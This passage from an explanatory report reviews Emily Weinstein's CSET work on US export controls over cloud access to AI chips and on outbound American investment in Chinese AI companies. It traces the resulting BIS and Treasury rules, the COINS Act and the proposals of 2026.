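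Weinstein and her co-authors recommended against the first option under the existing rules, and said only that something more targeted might be feasible. They expected foreign cloud companies to take Americans off their China sales teams, leaving the burden on American companies, which could not do the same. No other country had an equivalent of the U.S. persons controls, so allies could not easily help. Cloud companies also had no duty to find out who or where their customers were, so BIS could usually punish them only if it later discovered that they had known. And a Chinese customer might get similar performance by renting a larger number of unrestricted chips.

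Another problem with the second option was that, as CSET put it, it is "nearly impossible" to be confident that any Chinese organisation is purely commercial. If so, a cautious cloud company would have to treat almost every Chinese customer as a possible military one, and the narrow control would start to resemble the broad one.

### Catch-all controls and advanced AI

Also in 2023, as politicians and AI executives called for new rules after the release of GPT-4, Weinstein and Wolf pointed out that some existing rules already applied. *Catch-All Rules as Solution to AI Export Controls*, from the trade newsletter WTTL, credits them with writing CSET's *Don’t Forget the Catch-All Basics AI Export Controls*.

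Catch-all controls, which date from the early 1990s, depend on how a product will be used rather than on lists of goods or buyers. Exporters need a licence for any American item, however ordinary, if they know it will help make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. They count as knowing if they are aware that this is highly probable or deliberately avoid finding out. BIS can also require a licence by warning a company that a particular deal might serve such a purpose.

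Weinstein and Wolf applied this to AI with two examples. If a foreign company planned to pass an American AI model to a buyer who might use it to develop a missile, BIS could tell the company it needed a licence and then refuse to grant one. And an American who used a model to help develop a biological weapon would break the rules on U.S. persons even if the model was foreign or free to download. Because those rules govern the person's conduct rather than the software, Weinstein and Wolf think they also avoid the free-speech problems of restricting published code. The law of December 2022 could extend the same approach to Americans who used AI to help foreign intelligence services with surveillance.

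This usefully corrects the idea that AI was beyond the reach of the law, but it addresses only part of what people feared. The paper acknowledged that the rules do not cover developers who neither know of a weapons use nor have a warning from BIS, foreigners working with foreign technology, or activities entirely inside the United States with no foreigner involved. It mentioned warnings that AI might cause human extinction, then turned to military uses. Catch-all controls can be used to punish someone who helps build a weapon, but they do not protect against a system that causes harm its developers never intended.

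BIS had already stretched the idea in October 2022, when it used its power over activities that "could involve" weapons of mass destruction to stop Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China. That put work in a chip factory on the same legal footing as work on a nuclear bomb. Weinstein and Wolf called whether it belonged there "a critical topic of debate" without answering the question.

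### Policy at the end of 2026

The US government has now restricted remote access, though not in the way the 2023 study examined. BIS filed an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), exporters anywhere in the world need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China.

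"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Data centres that operate as a linked network count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

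Besides restricting remote access, the rule requires exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Many American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement. BIS also formally repealed most of the January 2025 rule on the worldwide distribution of AI chips, including its controls on the trained weights of AI models. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

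The new rule puts a condition on the chip, whereas the 2023 study examined how to regulate the person selling the service. A foreign cloud company therefore can't escape the rule by removing Americans from its sales team, which was one of the main concerns in the study. The rule is closer to the catch-all controls that Weinstein and Wolf described, since it depends on an exporter's knowledge of how a buyer will use a product. It is broader than the first option of 2023 in that it depends on where a company is headquartered, not where the user is. But it is narrower than the second option, because a Chinese military laboratory that rents a few dozen chips would fall below the limit.

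No public source credits Weinstein with any of this. She had already left the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

Congress may go further by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle whether BIS has authority over rented computing power. The bill had passed the House by June 2026. IAPS, an AI policy institute, supports it in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* but says the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Tan (2026) argues in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Washington will have to limit cloud access in some way if it keeps trying to hold China back from frontier AI.

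CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) argues for tighter rules because American cloud companies may be supplying China with the computing power it lacks. It says these companies should have to verify who their customers are, and it answers the objection that this amounts to surveillance by saying that the government would not see what customers do in the cloud. The 2023 study also said that cloud controls would probably fail without such checks.

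CSET later told BIS, in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, that cloud restrictions would push Chinese customers towards foreign suppliers, speed up China's own chip industry and leave Washington knowing less about Chinese AI. It thought the benefits would be small as long as China's chips were not far behind, so its conclusion depends on how wide that gap is now. Lind and Mastanduno raise an objection that applies whatever the size of the gap. They argue that controls leak, and that when the government extends them to stop the leaks, more countries have a reason to resist. The five countries added in November will be an early test of that prediction.

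## What did she and Ngor Luong find about American investment in Chinese AI?

Because export controls did not cover investment, an American fund in the early 2020s could still invest in some Chinese AI companies that American suppliers needed a licence to sell to. The government had no good count of how often this happened. Weinstein and Ngor Luong tried to provide one in *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, which CSET published on 1 February 2023.

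### The deals they counted

Weinstein and Luong used data for 2015 to 2021 from Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding. The appendices explain how they identified AI companies and classified them by main application. A looser definition of an AI company would have increased both the number of deals and the amount of money they counted.

They found that 167 American investors took part in 401, or 17 percent, of the 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, 37 percent of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised. The share of money is larger because Americans tended to join big rounds. Dividing the totals gives an average of about $100 million for deals with an American investor and $37 million for the rest.

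Chinese investors still dominated, acting alone in 92 percent of the deals that had no American participant, or about three quarters of all deals.

Ninety-one percent of the American deals came at venture capital stages, when a company is young and investors often advise it as well as fund it. GGV Capital, a venture firm, led with 43 deals, according to the South China Morning Post. Qualcomm Ventures had 13 and Intel Capital 11. Weinstein and Luong revised the study on 16 February after Qualcomm gave them new information, so Qualcomm's count may have changed. Even if none of these deals overlapped, the three firms would account for only a sixth of the American total.

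### Why $40.2 billion is too high

The $40.2 billion is the full value of every investment round that included an American investor, and Weinstein and Luong said they did not know how much of it Americans had contributed. In a 2021 deal they described later, for example, Goldman Sachs and 14 other investors put $700 million into 4Paradigm, a Chinese AI company. The study's method counts the full $700 million, but if Goldman was the only American investor and all 15 paid equal shares, the American contribution was about $47 million.

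Nikkei Asia's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* overstated the amount Americans invested, reporting that they had "funneled" more than $40 billion into the companies. A commentary in TIME understated the share of deals with an American investor, putting it at only 8 percent, probably by subtracting the 92 percent figure from 100. That figure is a share of only the deals without American investors.

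Crunchbase also does not record what investors provide besides money. Weinstein and Luong thought this help mattered most to young companies, which can gain coaching, contacts and a better reputation from a well-known backer. Luong told the Commission in February 2024 that Intel Capital's investment in Easy Tech, a Chinese AI chip company, raised the company's profile, and that a state-backed venture firm in Zhuhai then invested too. The example makes such benefits plausible, but the study does not measure how common they are or how much difference they make.

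Given these gaps, the study's recommendations were fairly cautious. Weinstein and Luong wanted the government to define its goals and run a pilot program to collect better data. They also proposed two restrictions aimed at particular companies. The Treasury Department would expand its list of Chinese military companies, and Americans would be barred from investing in companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List.

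### The executive order and the definition of AI

In an executive order signed on 9 August 2023, President Biden directed the U.S. Department of the Treasury to ban some American investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and to make investors report others. The Treasury asked for public comments on its plans in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023).

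The Treasury's draft definition of an AI system was very broad, covering any machine-based system that pursues given objectives by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would include film recommendation services as well as missile guidance systems. The Treasury therefore planned to ban investment only where a company developed AI "exclusively" for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, though it was also considering the word "primarily" instead.

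Weinstein and Luong replied in CSET's *Scoping AI for National Security* that it would be nearly impossible to identify an exclusively military AI system. Duolingo had put GPT-4 into a language-learning app, while Palantir was using similar models to process battlefield information. Kodiak Robotics, which began with self-driving freight trucks, had won a $50 million contract to develop reconnaissance vehicles for the US Army.

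### Restricting the company instead of the technology

They proposed starting with the Chinese company's ties to the military or the security services. The Treasury already had a suitable tool, its Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List, which barred Americans from buying securities in companies it linked to defence or surveillance. But the list was meant for publicly traded companies and included only a few private ones, such as Huawei. The Treasury also had not updated it since 2021.

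Weinstein and Luong wanted the ban to cover private companies in general, as well as loans and joint ventures. Officials could draw new names from the Entity List and a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. The ban would also extend to any company at least half owned by a listed one.

Suppose an American fund wants to invest in a Shenzhen start-up whose software recognises objects in camera images. Most of its customers are warehouses, but it also sells the software to a Chinese air force unit, which uses it to find vehicles in drone footage. Under the Treasury's "exclusively" test, the investment is legal because the software has a civilian use. A limit based on computing power probably wouldn't cover it either, since this kind of software takes far less computing power to train than a large language model. A ban on investing in any image-recognition company would cover it, but would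 also block investment in competitors that sell only to warehouses.

Under the list approach, the fund could not invest in the start-up once the Treasury had listed it, but could still invest in the start-up's purely civilian competitors. This is a better result than the alternatives give, but only if the Treasury knows about the air force contract, since otherwise the investment would go ahead.

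Weinstein and Luong gave other reasons for preferring a list. A technical definition broad enough to include self-driving vehicles could disrupt car production around the world, and one based on today's systems could soon be out of date. A list would also give investors a clear answer from the government, whereas under a vague rule a careful fund might turn down a deal that a less careful competitor accepted.

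On 29 September 2023, Weinstein and Luong submitted a formal comment to the Treasury with Emily Kilcrease and Tim Fist of CNAS and Sarah Bauerle Danzman of Indiana University and the Atlantic Council. *Comments on Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies* (Bauerle Danzman, Fist and colleagues, 2023) supported company-based restrictions as one part of a package. It also proposed replacing "exclusively used" with "intended, entirely or in part", and adding a ban for the most advanced AI models, defined by technical parameters.

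That last request is somewhat at odds with Weinstein and Luong's warning about technical thresholds. It makes more sense as a supplement, because a powerful general-purpose model could be useful to the Chinese military even if its developer was not on any list. The five also asked the Treasury for clear indicators of when an investment brings benefits besides money. Weinstein also discussed the proposed rules in an opinion article for Barron's, which, according to CSET, drew on the investment study.

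### Objections

Chinese companies may not need American money. According to the commentary in TIME, American venture funding for Chinese companies had already fallen from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2022, and companies were looking to the Middle East for capital. The China Project's *Chinese tech will lose more than money* reported that observers also expected China's investment system to cope. The study's finding that about three quarters of deals involved only Chinese investors supports this view.

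In their joint comment, Weinstein and Luong accepted that investors from other countries might replace American money, but argued that American investors' advice and reputation would be harder to replace. They urged Washington to coordinate with allies, and Luong repeated the point in her testimony. The objection that American money is replaceable has since grown stronger. Foreign participation in Chinese AI venture deals has declined and state-linked funds have become more important, according to PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026), so a ban would now stop less American investment.

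Military links are hard to trace, which is a more direct problem for a list. In CSET's *A Guide to the Proposed Outbound Investment Regulations*, published on 6 October 2023, Weinstein and Luong tested the Treasury's draft on real deals. They found no military contract for 7Invensun, an eye-tracking company that Qualcomm had backed in 2016, but the company had published research with a Chinese air force university on pilots' eye movements during training. They could not establish whether Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for self-driving cars and had received money from Intel Capital, had any military ties.

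The exercise also showed that it was somewhat unclear what the draft would ban. Weinstein and Luong thought it would probably ban investment in 4Paradigm, which had a Chinese military contract. Four months later, Luong cited the company as an example of why the word "exclusively" was too narrow, since 4Paradigm also served civilian customers. Luong's later reading seems closer to the draft's wording.

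Weinstein and Luong acknowledged that companies might change their names or hide their affiliations, forcing officials to play "whack-a-mole", but said they knew of no better option. As a safety net, they wanted investors to report a wider range of AI deals so that the Treasury could cancel the worst ones. They advised using that power rarely, because investors who feared it might stop reporting. The reports would help with hidden affiliations, but officials would still have to trace them, a difficulty that Weinstein's cloud study had also raised.

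A third objection, made in the Wilson Center's *Beware the Unintended Consequences of Investment Restrictions*, is that American investors and Chinese start-ups learn from each other, so cutting the connection would hurt both. Weinstein and Luong did not answer it in either post. But their proposal would do less of this damage than a general ban, because Americans could still invest in Chinese companies that were not on the list.

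### The final rule and the COINS Act

The Treasury published its final rule in November 2024, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule bans investment in companies that develop AI exclusively for military, intelligence or mass surveillance purposes, or that intend it for such purposes. It also bans investment in developers of any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>24</sup> if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Investors have to notify the Treasury if the system was trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Americans cannot invest in companies on certain government lists, including the military-industrial list and the Entity List, if those companies do work that would normally require only a notification.

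All three parts of the joint comment's AI package therefore have a counterpart in the rule. That does not prove that the comment caused them, since many companies and trade groups also wrote to the Treasury. The rule also relies less on lists than Weinstein and Luong's proposal does, because being on a list matters only if the company also works in one of the restricted technologies. The start-up in Shenzhen would probably fall under the ban because it knowingly sells its software for a military purpose, but the American fund would have to find this out itself.

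Congress then gave the program a firmer legal basis, as the joint comment had urged. The earlier program had relied on the president's emergency economic powers, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. President Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act on 18 December 2025. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the restricted technologies, and adds others such as Russia and Iran to the countries it targets.

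It also requires the Treasury to publish a database of foreign companies that work in the restricted technologies. Weinstein and Luong wanted something similar, but White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes* describes this database as non-exhaustive. Investors will still have to make their own inquiries, because a company's absence from the database will not prove that an investment is legal.

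The Treasury's plan for carrying out the act, proposed on 22 October 2026, moves much further from their approach. It would ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has mostly been relaxed about technology controls. The rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases, as Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*.

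Officials would no longer have to separate military AI from civilian AI, which Weinstein and Luong had considered nearly impossible. But the ban would also cover the Shenzhen start-up's civilian competitors. Their list was meant to avoid that kind of overreach. The proposal is open for comment until 7 December 2026, and the Treasury must issue final regulations by 13 March 2027. Until then, the existing rule remains in force.
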